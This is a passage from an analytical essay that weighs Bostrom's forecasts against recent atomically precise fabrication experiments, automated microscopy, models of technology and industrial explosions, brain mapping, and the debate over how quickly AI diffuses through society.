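*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The company's researchers scatter tall molecules of known structure over a silicon surface and bring a second piece of silicon, with a flat end, close to them. Each molecule serves as a tip, and the flat end is the workpiece. The researchers can use one molecule for a reaction and a fresh one to inspect the result. In 27 of 28 trials, they removed a single chosen hydrogen atom from the workpiece with the voltage switched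 off, so bringing the molecule and workpiece together mechanically was enough to cause the reaction.

Removing atoms is only half of construction. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, report that the company can also add them. The work takes place in a vacuum at 4 kelvin, four degrees above absolute zero, on silicon with a protective layer of hydrogen. To add a pair of carbon atoms, the researchers do the following:

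1. They use voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms from the workpiece, which leaves two silicon atoms ready to bond.
2. They strip a protective iodine atom from a tool molecule, exposing a reactive pair of carbon atoms.
3. They line up the tool with the prepared spot, switch off the voltage and bring the two together, going 0.05 nanometres deeper on each attempt, until a carbon atom bonds to the silicon.
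4. They pull the surfaces apart. The carbon pair breaks away from the tool, tips over and bonds to the other silicon atom.

They can also place a new pair on top of an old one to make a chain of four carbon atoms. Cowie and colleagues give success rates for the four stages of building two such chains side by side:

| Stage | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
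| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair as well | 27 of 32 | 84% |

If the stages are independent, the chance of completing all four without an error is about 70%. The most common failure with a known cause, seen in 9 of the 351 attempts, was that the tool picked up a nearby hydrogen atom instead of delivering its carbon. The largest carbon pattern in the paper is an X of nine pairs, or 18 atoms. At a 93% success rate per pair, an attempt to build the X would finish without an error a little more than half the time.

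The researchers identified each structure by comparing microscope images with simulations and ruling out alternatives, not by seeing the carbon atoms directly. The evidence for the single pairs is strong, because their appearance was consistent and closely matched the simulation. The evidence for the chains is a little weaker, because the simulated image has a feature that the real one lacks, which the researchers attribute to limited resolution.

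A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), reports that on bare silicon, without the hydrogen layer, the same tool delivered its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts (54%). When it failed, it tended to pull a silicon atom out of the surface instead. The researchers could rarely make more than about five planned changes in a row.

They then designed a tool for removing silicon. They strengthened the bond to the carbon pair by replacing the germanium atom that held it with a carbon atom, and they shortened the tool's legs. The tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin. Even with no failures in 100 attempts, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%, so the result does not guarantee success over thousands of steps.

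These results contradict part of Smalley's final letter. The reactions take place without water or enzymes, and the machine only moves the parts straight together and apart, yet the reactions usually produce the intended product. But Smalley was right that the chemistry around the reacting atoms matters a great deal. The tool is an elaborate molecule that chemists had to design, and the original version became reliable only on a carefully prepared surface. Very few reactions work so far.

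The experiments also give mixed support to Drexler's reliance on calculation. A simple comparison of bond strengths suggested that the carbon pair should bind very slightly more strongly to the tool than to the silicon, but it nearly always stayed on the prepared silicon. Cowie and colleagues reproduced the transfer with a more detailed simulation, but the difference between the two bonds was so small that only an experiment could show how often each would break. Outside researchers will have trouble fully checking the results because the company treats the data behind the silicon experiments as its intellectual property.

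### Moving whole molecules

In 2025, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee used an AI-controlled microscope to build a larger pattern from 37 carbon monoxide molecules on copper at 9.7 kelvin (Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States*).

One program finds the molecules in a microscope image, and another assigns each to a target position. A third, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses the voltage, current and speed with which the microscope's tip drags a molecule. It first learned from a set of mostly random moves, receiving a higher reward the closer a molecule came to its target, and continued to learn as it worked.

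The pattern took about 900 moves over 25 hours, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026). That is about 24 moves per molecule. The article, which comes from the US Department of Energy, says that the AI worked without a human operator, but later explains that a person sometimes has to repair the tip. Narasimha and colleagues call the process semi-automated and report that people made such repairs while the AI was building this pattern.

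"Atom by atom" is a misleading description of the Oak Ridge experiment, because the AI moved whole molecules and made no new ones. Carbon monoxide sits loosely on copper, and the tip slides it from place to place. CBN's researchers, by contrast, form covalent bonds, the strong bonds that hold most solid objects and molecules together. The experiment is therefore a good test of automation but not an example of mechanosynthesis.

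Loose molecules make automation much easier. If one ends up in the wrong place, the AI can take another image and push it again, so a low success rate only slows the work. A carbon pair that has bonded in the wrong place is much harder to remove. But a pattern of loose molecules would fall apart if it warmed up, so it could never be a machine part. The Oak Ridge team made the pattern so that electrons in the copper would behave as they do in graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and measurements confirmed that they did.

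### Errors and their correction

At a 93% success rate per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.93¹⁰⁰, or about 0.07%. An even chance of building a billion-atom assembler one atom at a time without a mistake would require an error rate of about one in 1.4 billion, a hundred million times lower than CBN's 7% error rate for placing a carbon pair.

The comparison is too harsh if a machine can notice and repair its mistakes. If it could repair every mistake and try again, completing 100 steps with a 93% chance of success per attempt would take about 108 attempts on average. Otherwise, the outcome depends on how many mistakes it can't repair. If it could repair nine out of ten, about half of its 100-step projects would succeed, but fewer than one in a thousand of its 1,000-step projects would.

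Living cells reach very low error rates in this way when they copy DNA. The initial rate is roughly one error in 100,000 letters, and proofreading and repair reduce it to about one in a billion or less. Drexler also planned for spare parts so that a factory could tolerate some faults. A diamond beam with one wrong atom would probably still be good, but a wrong atom at the working end of a tool could ruin everything the tool made.

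So far, researchers have shown only a few simple repairs. When one of CBN's tools dislodged an extra silicon atom and left it on the surface, the researchers picked it up with another tool. Two other groups have put single hydrogen atoms back on silicon, which restores the protection at that spot. The Nottingham researchers had tried the same thing and failed. Nobody has shown a general way to remove a misplaced carbon pair and start again.

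### Speed, temperature and self-copying

Even without errors, a single microscope could never make a useful amount of material. If a billion microscopes each added a carbon pair every minute, they would take about 48 billion years to make a kilogram. The Oak Ridge AI could run continuously, but it controlled only one tip. Drexler's design would need enormous numbers of tools working in parallel, each about a million times smaller than an ordinary robot arm and many millions of times faster than today's microscopes.

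Each of CBN's molecular tools also delivers only one pair of carbon atoms, after which the researchers move to a fresh one. Ordinary chemistry can supply plenty of these molecules, but a factory would need a way to reload its tools or bring in new ones millions of times a second.

Low temperatures make all this work easier because atoms move much less at 4 kelvin than at room temperature, and loose molecules stay where the tip leaves them. CBN's carbon structures survived for days or weeks at 4 kelvin. Their strong bonds may well survive warming too, but that would not show that the structures can be built in a warm factory. The silicon removal at 77 kelvin is encouraging because cheap liquid nitrogen can keep equipment that cold. No comparable result exists for adding carbon at room temperature.

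Cooling would take a lot of power at Drexler's speeds. In the hydrogen experiment, Barrera and colleagues calculated that each transfer released about 2 electronvolts of energy. If a one-kilogram factory released that much energy as heat for every carbon atom and built its own mass in 1,000 seconds, it would give off about 16 kilowatts. To keep it at 4 kelvin in a warm room, even a perfect refrigerator would need about 1.2 megawatts. The factory would therefore have to run warmer, work more slowly or recover most of the energy. The 2006 committee likewise thought that large-scale manufacturing would need nearly perfect efficiency.

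Self-copying is the furthest away. A machine that copies itself must make or obtain all its parts and then assemble them. CBN's equipment cannot make its own vacuum chamber, refrigerator, electronics or conventionally made silicon chips. Engineers could start with machines that only make parts for other machines, as ordinary factories do, but production would then grow no faster than people could supply the rest. None of the recent experiments has produced a moving part, let alone an arm that could carry out the next reaction.

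## Whether superintelligence would bring molecular manufacturing

Chemists can now place a few carbon atoms where they want them, but they are very far from building a machine that copies itself. In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom expected superintelligence to make such machines possible, explaining briefly that a superhuman AI "could tell us how to go about it". He also argued that nanotechnology would quickly lead to superhuman AI.

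### The two-way link

For superintelligence to lead to assemblers, assemblers must be physically possible, the superintelligence must find a way to build one, and somebody must carry out the plan. If no set of reactions can build an assembler, a cleverer designer won't help, which is why Bostrom added "if such is feasible". If assemblers are possible, how soon they arrive depends on how long it takes to find a method and carry it out.

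Bostrom thought that strong nanotechnology was probably compatible with known physics, which would leave only the "bootstrapping" problem of making nanomachines without already having nanomechanical tools. A superintelligence would have to start with ordinary laboratory instruments, make crude molecular tools with them, and use those to make better ones. Nobody knows how many generations of tools this would take. If it took twenty, and each took three months to build and test, the work would last five years however fast the superintelligence could think, unless it found a way to skip some generations.

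Bostrom's 2009 essay gives a more general reason to expect rapid development. It argues that civilisation advances only as fast as human brains allow, and lists advanced molecular manufacturing among the technologies that a superintelligence could develop quickly. Even if brain power is the main limit today, removing that limit would leave another, such as a shortage of equipment. Whether assemblers would come quickly therefore depends on how much development could speed up before the next limit constrained it.

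Nanotechnology could also lead to superintelligence if engineers used it to build copies of the best human brains that run several orders of magnitude faster. Bostrom thought they could then add more neurons and connections. His 2005 postscript to *How Long Before Superintelligence?* describes a related route called uploading, in which researchers map a particular person's brain in three dimensions and simulate it on a computer. A fast upload would be a weak superintelligence, and people might then improve its design.

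This direction is more demanding because it requires mature nanotechnology, a way to record the brain's structure and enough neuroscience to make a working copy of it. It also matters less than it did in 1997, because developers have built today's AI without assemblers or copied brains. It would become important again if current methods stalled well short of superintelligence.

### Scanning a preserved brain

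In a 1994 article, Ralph Merkle, one of the researchers behind the recent carbon experiments, worked out how nanomachines might record a brain. The article appeared in *Cryonics*, the magazine of Alcor, an organisation that freezes people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Merkle wanted to repair frozen brains, not to build AI. Tiny machines would take the tissue apart, computers would work out where each piece belonged, and other machines would put it there.

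Merkle calculated how much memory this would need. If 100 bits describe the position and type of one atom, and storing a bit takes 10 atoms, the record needs 1,000 atoms for every atom in the brain. A brain's volume is a little over a litre, so the memory would fill a little over a cubic metre. Describing whole molecules instead of individual atoms would take far less space. Merkle also quotes an estimate that the connections in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, store about 10¹³ bits, or 1.25 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk drive.

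Nobody knows how much detail is needed to reproduce a mind. If a map of the cells and their connections is enough, researchers can make one with microscopes. Merkle himself argued this in a report for Xerox, *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (1989), and predicted a complete map of the human brain's connections within "a few decades". In *Revival of Alcor Patients* (2018), he claimed only that scanning a brain to simulate it "could benefit" from nanorobots.

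*Viewing the brain's nanostructure* (Physics Today, 2024) describes how researchers from Google, Harvard and elsewhere used electron microscopes and image-analysis software to reconstruct a cubic millimetre of human brain, including tens of thousands of neurons and millions of connections. That is less than a millionth of the whole brain. If the volume researchers could map doubled every year, they could map a complete brain in about twenty more years. Mapping a brain does not require nanomachines, though they might make it faster.

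A map also has to show how each cell responds to its signals, or let researchers work that out. In 1986, biologists published a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Decades later, researchers were still struggling to reproduce the worm's behaviour from it.

### The technology explosion

A broader form of Bostrom's claim is that machine researchers would speed up invention in general, whether or not assemblers are possible. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse call this a technology explosion in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that it would probably bring as much progress within ten years as a century would at the recent pace.

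They start by comparing how fast human and AI research grow. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. In their conservative scenario, once AI can do as much research as all human researchers together, its capacity grows fivefold each year, because algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient and the computing power available to run AI doubles. Limits on the power supply rule out larger training runs in this scenario. After ten years, AI's research effort has grown about ten-million-fold. In the aggressive scenario, it grows 25-fold a year, or about a hundred-trillion-fold over the same period.

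To turn effort into progress, they use a standard economic model:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. Doubling research effort makes progress only about 1.7 times as fast, because researchers get in one another's way. Doubling the level of technology means the same effort produces less than a fifth of the previous growth rate, because the easier discoveries have already been made. In this model, a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold, or roughly to double every year. Research effort grows far more than that in the conservative scenario, which gives more than 300 years of progress.

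The result depends heavily on how much research people or machines can do in parallel. In a note, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a model in which a growing workforce soon runs out of tasks that can be done without waiting for other tasks to finish. Progress then depends on the logarithm of effort, so ten million times the effort makes progress only about 13 times as fast. If effort grows steadily over a decade, progress reaches that pace only at the end, and the ten years bring about 70 years' worth of progress at the original rate. This model leaves out the growing difficulty of making discoveries. They concede that under these assumptions "the case no longer seems clear".

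Even 70 years of progress in ten would be astonishing, but it need not include assemblers. A century's worth of new mathematics, software, materials and medicines would count as a technology explosion. Chan and colleagues mention large-scale atom-by-atom manufacturing only as a possible result of an intelligence explosion. A technology explosion is therefore considerably more likely than one that includes molecular manufacturing.

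### The industrial explosion

MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect an industrial explosion, in which physical production grows very fast because machines build the machines used in production. Today, a country that keeps adding machines eventually runs short of people to operate them. If AI could control robots as skilful as human workers, the robots could mine the materials, build the factories and make more robots.

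They illustrate the possible speed with automated factories that take two years to build copies of themselves. If three quarters of the factories make new factories and the rest make other goods, the number of factories grows by 75% every two years and doubles in about two and a half years. Ordinary high-tech factories take one to three years to build, though Tesla's Shanghai factory took ten months.

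MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a robot that costs $100,000, plus $25,000 a year to run. It works almost continuously and replaces about five employees who earn $50,000 each, so it pays for itself in less than six months. This is plausible for the first robots but too optimistic for the hundred-millionth, because so many robots would drive down the price of their work. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise that the market would eventually become saturated.

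The researcher Damon Binder used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate how fast an economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. Output would double roughly every year, according to *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Forethought's summary of an interview with him.

None of these estimates requires molecular manufacturing. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* puts it third in a sequence, after AI-directed human workers and self-reproducing robots. Biotechnology might also contribute. A reader commenting on *The industrial explosion* proposes breeding enormous numbers of small, fast-growing creatures and merging them into larger "biorobots", much as a caterpillar's tissue becomes a butterfly. This is highly speculative, but a population of fruit flies can double its total weight in less than a week, which shows that complex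 machinery can copy itself without resembling the stiff, dry machines Drexler described.

Robots and factories would still be much slower than the assemblers Drexler imagined. Production that doubles every year takes ten years to grow a thousandfold, while assemblers that double in number every 1,000 seconds would take less than three hours. Ordinary industry also depends on particular materials. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, producing a hundred times as much energy with today's solar panels would take about 20 billion tons of copper, three times the world's known and estimated resources. They think better mining methods could extract copper from poorer rock, or engineers could find substitutes.

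### Experiments, equipment and trials

The main objection to a technology explosion is that physical research is limited more by experiments, equipment and trials than by ideas. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI with superhuman abilities in all areas might not speed up technology much. Experiments take time, specialised materials need new supply chains, and companies have to comply with regulations.

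Mathematics mostly avoids these delays because a computer can check a proof, as in the Navier–Stokes run. A biologist may need weeks to find out whether an idea works, and a disappointing result may come from a contaminated sample rather than a bad idea.

The drug rentosertib shows how much longer it can take to test a drug than to design it. Insilico Medicine used AI to find this treatment for lung scarring. The company says that going from choosing a biological target to choosing a molecule took about 18 months, and that tests on people began around the start of 2022. In September 2026 Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company applies for approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. If the AI had chosen the molecule instantly, it would have saved about a year and a half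 out of more than ten years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for such delays, but perhaps not enough. In another note, they treat research as 70% thinking and 30% physical work and equipment, based on labour's share of American research spending. For progress to be ten times as fast without more equipment, thinking would have to increase 80-fold instead of 21-fold. Their AI scenarios easily provide an 80-fold increase.

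But this formula lets thought replace equipment without limit, so ten million times as much thinking in the same laboratories counts as about 80,000 times as much research. A chemist with one microscope can avoid many useless experiments by thinking harder, but can't get 80,000 times as much information out of the microscope. The formula may be reasonable for doubling or tripling the number of researchers, but nobody has evidence that it holds for a ten-million-fold increase.

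MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that overall progress is an average across fields. Fields that rely on reasoning and computation could advance so fast that the average is high even if particle physics and medicine barely move. This is a good defence of the technology explosion, but it doesn't support the case for assemblers, because molecular manufacturing needs progress in one particular experimental science.

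### Ways around the laboratory

AI can sometimes replace experiments with predictions. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of work to match one year of its output. They must be assuming that laboratories become much faster, because at the current rate of roughly 15,000 structures a year, determining 200 million would take over 13,000 years.

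AlphaFold is a less encouraging example for molecular manufacturing. It learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had spent decades determining. No comparable collection of mechanosynthesis results exists, since the recent carbon experiments amount to a few hundred attempts at a handful of reactions. An AI system could instead calculate the behaviour of atoms from quantum mechanics, but exact calculations for more than a few atoms take too much computing power to be feasible, and approximate ones can be wrong when two outcomes are almost equally likely.

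AI can also choose better experiments. In 2025 the company Chai Discovery used an AI model to design antibodies, proteins that attach to a particular target, for 52 different targets. The company made and tested at most 20 designs for each one. It found a working antibody for half of the targets, and the whole process took less than two weeks. About 16% of the designs worked, which the company said was over a hundred times the rate of earlier computational methods. The tests themselves were no faster, but the company needed far fewer of them.

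Better choices of which drugs to test could matter even in medicine. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach patients. If AI raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, the same number of trials, each taking just as long, would produce twice as many drugs.

Automated laboratories can also speed up the experiments. In 2025 researchers at North Carolina State University described a laboratory that keeps chemicals flowing and measures the reaction every half second, instead of waiting for one experiment to finish before starting the next. It collected at least ten times as much data as their earlier method, and software used the data to choose which conditions to test next.

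More data is useful only if the software interprets it correctly. In 2023 the automated A-Lab in Berkeley reported making 41 new materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the measurements and concluded that none of the materials was new, partly because the software had misinterpreted X-ray data. An automated fabrication laboratory would face the same risk, because researchers still identify the structures they build by comparing blurry images with simulations.

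Running many experiments at once is the simplest remedy, but it works only when the experiments don't depend on one another. A trial that follows patients for a year takes a year no matter how many hospitals take part. Mechanosynthesis has an advantage because each attempt can be brief. To be 95% confident that a reaction fails less than once in a million attempts, researchers would need about three million attempts without a failure. At one attempt a minute, a single microscope would take almost six years, but a hundred microscopes would take three weeks.

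A superintelligence would probably greatly shorten the search for reliable reactions if it had enough microscopes. It would have more trouble shortening the sequence of tools that build better tools, because each generation must be built before it can build the next.

### What to look for in atomically precise fabrication

AI does not yet appear to be the deciding factor in this field. Human chemists designed the molecules that place carbon on silicon. At Oak Ridge, AI moved the microscope's tip, but a patient technician could have made the same pattern. Better automation of this kind would save labour, but it would not show that AI can solve the chemical problems that have held researchers back.

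A fair test would compare human and AI designers with access to the same equipment. For example, chemists and an AI system could each design fifty molecular tools for reactions that nobody has yet made reliable. Experimenters would build and test all hundred without knowing who designed which. If 40 of the AI's tools worked and only 5 of the chemists' did, a lack of good designs would clearly be a large part of the field's problem, and AI would be helping to solve it. If both sets did equally badly, the main obstacle would probably be something other than design.

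Accurate predictions by an AI system would be further evidence. Researchers had to measure how often the carbon tool works on each kind of silicon surface because they could not calculate this. If an AI system could publish such success rates for dozens of new tools before the tools are tested, and usually be right, laboratories could skip most of the experiments that would fail.

The pace of the whole field is harder to interpret. If a company found a hundred new reactions in a year, the reason might be AI, or it might be that the company bought fifty more microscopes. Outsiders could tell which only if the company disclosed how many hours of microscope time each reaction took before and after AI began choosing the experiments.

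## How quickly new abilities change a society, and whether anyone can foresee it

Bostrom's argument also depends on new technologies taking effect faster than institutions can absorb them. An invention changes a society only once people use it or have it used against them. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and habits after its invention, took decades for electricity, and critics of Bostrom expect much the same of AI.

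### Fuller's objection and Bostrom's reply

The sociologist Steve Fuller accepted in 2003 that machines might outsmart people within fifty years, but doubted that this would matter as much as Bostrom thought. In a passage that Bostrom quotes in his reply to critics, Fuller accused futurologists of seeing history as led "from the front", by elites. He thought its course depended on knowledge available to "a critical mass of reasonably well-resourced people" whose activities reinforce one another. He would take Bostrom more seriously if there were reason to think that ordinary middle-class people around the world would have ready access to superhuman computers. Until then, he considered spreading existing computers more important than inventing cleverer ones.

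Fuller's example was the terrorism of the time. The attackers of September 2001 changed world politics with flying lessons, airline tickets and small knives, all of which middle-class people could buy. The atomic bomb is a counterexample. Hardly anyone except the few governments that built it has ever controlled one, yet it has shaped relations between the great powers since 1945. A bomb affects people who don't have one, whereas a medicine or a computer program mostly helps those who use it. Fuller's objection is therefore much stronger for useful products than for weapons.

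Bostrom replied that elites, the middle class and the poor can each influence history at different times. He did not know how long ordinary people would have to wait for their own AIs, but he argued that even a few early systems could have large effects through their inventions. These systems might design molecular assemblers, which would copy themselves cheaply and make food, materials, spaceships, weapons and computer hardware that could run more AIs.

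Part of this reply works without assemblers. A few AIs in one company's data centre could find a better algorithm or a flaw in widely used software, and the discovery could reach the whole world in a day. Physical goods would spread more slowly. If an AI designed a solar panel twice as good as today's, assemblers might make enough of them within weeks. Without assemblers, companies would have to build factories, and even if output doubled every year, the new panel would take six to seven years to go from 1% of the market to all of it.

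Assemblers would also solve only the problem of supply. A free medicine would still need a regulator's approval, and a free house would need land and planning permission. In his reply, Bostrom assumes that products change society soon after they become available, but that is much of what Fuller doubted.

Access to AI spread widely without assemblers. OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, who mostly reach its products through phones and computers they would own anyway. The world has come much closer to meeting Fuller's condition than he seems to have expected. But the systems these people use are not superhuman in most fields, and AI companies have stronger, unreleased models.

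### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known modern version of the objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with people and organisations in control throughout. They think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent.

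They argue that a new AI method goes through several stages before it changes society, and that each has its own speed limits. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives an example of each stage and a way to measure it:

| Stage | Example | Suitable measure | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
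| Innovation | A code editor with AI built in | Studies of how much a product helps its users | A capable model may still be unreliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Products tailored closely to each person | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and customs have to change |

A benchmark score is poor evidence of economic change. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. Automating the legal tasks that are easiest to mark, such as sorting requests by area of law, would change the profession least.

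The main historical evidence is the electrification of factories. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that electricity did little for measured productivity until nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from simply replacing steam power with electricity, and saw large gains only when they rebuilt their factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. Nobody knew in advance which arrangements would work, so each industry had to experiment.

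Their other example is the self-driving car, which improves with practice, as the chess program AlphaZero did. AlphaZero surpassed every human player within hours by playing against itself, but a self-driving car's mistakes can kill people, so developers could expand its practice only gradually, over more than twenty years. Many companies also depend on know-how that nobody has written down, and they may not want to share private data with an AI developer, so an AI system might have to learn similar lessons separately in each company.

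Even when people adopt AI, the benefits may be smaller than expected. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of legal services. The two sides in a lawsuit compete, so if AI lets both write twice as many documents, the verdict may be no fairer.

The historical evidence is good enough to show that delays happen, but not to predict how long the next one will last, because only a few technologies have been as general as electricity and the delay seems to vary. The IMF (2025) reports that productivity gains from information technology were larger and came faster than those from early steam power, and infers that societies have become better at exploiting new technologies. If so, forty years is probably too long an estimate for AI.

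Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), when they announced a research organisation to study such delays. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They reject the idea that superintelligence will remove every obstacle, and they also disagree with people who want to protect existing professions and rules from change.

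One objection to the prediction that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases is that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that they do, but ask whether regulators could speed up testing, for example by accepting some computer simulations in place of experiments.

This is a sensible approach to policy, but it makes the forecast harder to test. AI could transform medicine within a few years if reformers succeed, or take decades if they fail, and either outcome would fit the claim that institutions set the pace. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in the guide that their view is "as much a prescription as a prediction". They make one dated forecast, that the world in 2027 will look "pretty much like the world in 2025", which will soon be testable, although "pretty much" is vague.

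### Whether AI could speed up its own adoption

AI might be able to advise a factory owner on how to rearrange the factory, which electricity could not do. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) reduces the whole dispute to whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, including manage other AIs, and sees no reason why it should not. Developers could pay people to record themselves doing any job that AI still does badly, then train the next model on the recordings.

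An AI that learned to reorganise one insurance company could pass the skill to thousands of copies, and each copy could advise another company. Entrepreneurs could also start new companies with AI staff instead of waiting for old ones to change. These possibilities weaken the comparison with electrification, because much of the delay in electrification came from people slowly working out what to do.

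How much time AI would save depends on what causes the delay. Suppose a technology would normally take 20 years to spread: 5 for companies to develop products, 10 for companies to learn to use them, and 5 for governments to change the law. If AI makes product development instant, 15 years remain. If it also makes companies learn ten times as fast, 6 years remain, 5 of them spent changing the law. AI would then have to change politics as well to speed things up much further.

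Narayanan and Kapoor answer in the guide that many limits on AI lie outside the AI system, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

Their answer is convincing for a limit such as a compulsory drug trial, but much less so when users are slow to learn, because a better design can leave them with less to learn. In the guide's example, almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. When GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically, use of the thinking models rose dramatically, although users had not changed their habits or received any training.

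Institutions can also move quickly when they have a strong reason to. Vaccines normally take many years to develop, but in 2020 regulators authorised the first Covid vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. Companies ran stages of testing in parallel and manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Governments that feared falling behind a rival in AI might take similar shortcuts. But the vaccine trials still took months, and governments accepted the expense because the emergency was obvious.

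AI might also get around institutions by persuading the people who run them. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting political events such as elections. Good experiments could disprove this long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

Some structural changes would need very few adopters. Anthropic's rapid handover of research work to Claude suggests that AI companies have been the quickest to adopt their own products. Their engineers understand the technology, have access to company data and need few outside approvals. A feedback loop in AI research could be well under way before most other employers had reorganised. The resulting inventions would still face the usual delays outside the company, except for weapons and other things that work without the public's cooperation.

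### What the adoption figures measure

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

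The Census and Gallup figures are compatible because they count different things. The Census Bureau counts businesses, so a corner shop counts as much as a supermarket chain, and most businesses are small. Gallup counts employees, many of whom work for large companies or use a chatbot even though their employer hasn't adopted one. Its broadest figure includes people who asked a chatbot for help only three times in a year.

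Hours of use are a better measure of generative AI's economic effect than the number of users. By August 2024, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, according to Narayanan. He puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at between 0.125% and 0.875%, which implies that people get about 25% more done while using AI. At that rate, AI would have to assist with a fifth of all working hours to raise productivity by 5%.

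Narayanan and Kapoor question the claim that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies by considering how many hours people use it. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers reached only 20% within three. But computers were expensive, and people who bought one probably used it for many hours, while a chatbot is free to try. They conclude that, depending on the measure, generative AI may even have been adopted more slowly than the personal computer.

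The guide was less successful in arguing that ChatGPT's growth had slowed. The service reached 100 million users in about two months, which the guide attributes to curious people trying something new. It then apparently took about a year to reach 200 million. But Tech.eu reported in October 2025 that it had more than 800 million weekly users, so demand extended beyond the early enthusiasts. User counts don't show how much these people changed the way they work.

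McKinsey's result has at least two explanations. Companies may be at the same stage as factories that had bought electric motors but not yet rearranged their machines. In that case, profits should rise later without much further improvement in AI. Or today's AI may not be useful enough to most companies, in which case profits won't rise until the models improve.

These figures provide little direct evidence about superintelligence. People hesitate to use today's AI partly because it makes mistakes and somebody has to check its work. A system that rarely made mistakes would remove that reason, though the public might trust it less. The surveys also cover AI as a tool that existing firms give their staff. If new companies run almost entirely by AI began to replace existing ones, the new companies' share of the economy's output would be better evidence.

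Adoption figures would be more informative if researchers tracked the delay between AI becoming good enough for a task and its wide use, for successive uses of AI. For insurance claims, for instance, they could measure the time from when AI could handle them well enough to when half of all insurers used it for that. If the delay were six years for insurance claims, then four for bookkeeping and two for contracts, past technologies would be a poor guide to how fast a superintelligence's inventions would spread. If it stayed at about six years while the models became far more capable, Narayanan and Kapoor's case would be much stronger.

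### Preparing without prediction

Some critics object to forecasting such changes at all. In a paper on the social effects of nanotechnology, the science-policy scholars Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz called predictability "irrelevant". They argued that a society can prepare for the future if it has a good base of knowledge, learns from experience, watches the present closely and has institutions that adapt quickly.

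In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) answers that every item on their list depends on prediction. Experience is useful only if its lessons will still apply, and choosing a resilient institution requires some idea of what it will have to withstand. He adds that predictability is a matter of degree. For example, it may be hard to say where a traveller will be after one hour but easy to say that she will have reached her destination after five.

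Bostrom is right that preparation always involves some prediction, but Crow and Sarewitz could accept this without much damage to their argument. A city that keeps an emergency fund predicts only that something will go wrong, and doesn't need to know whether it will be a flood or a fire. Bostrom also makes a better argument, that there may be traps people can avoid only through foresight. Learning from experience, which works well for mistakes that a society survives and can correct, is useless against one that destroys the society.

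Bostrom thinks the long-term development of technology may be easier to predict than its timing. His "technological completion conjecture" is that if research never effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If assemblers are possible, for example, someone would eventually obtain the abilities they offer, even if governments gave the research little money for a century. Bostrom says the conjecture could be false because some possible technologies may be too difficult ever to develop.

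The conjecture also leaves out most of what people want to know. Bostrom points out that people may not use a capability they have, and that its uses and effects are often hard to predict. So although he defends forecasting in general, he concedes a good deal to his critics on social change.

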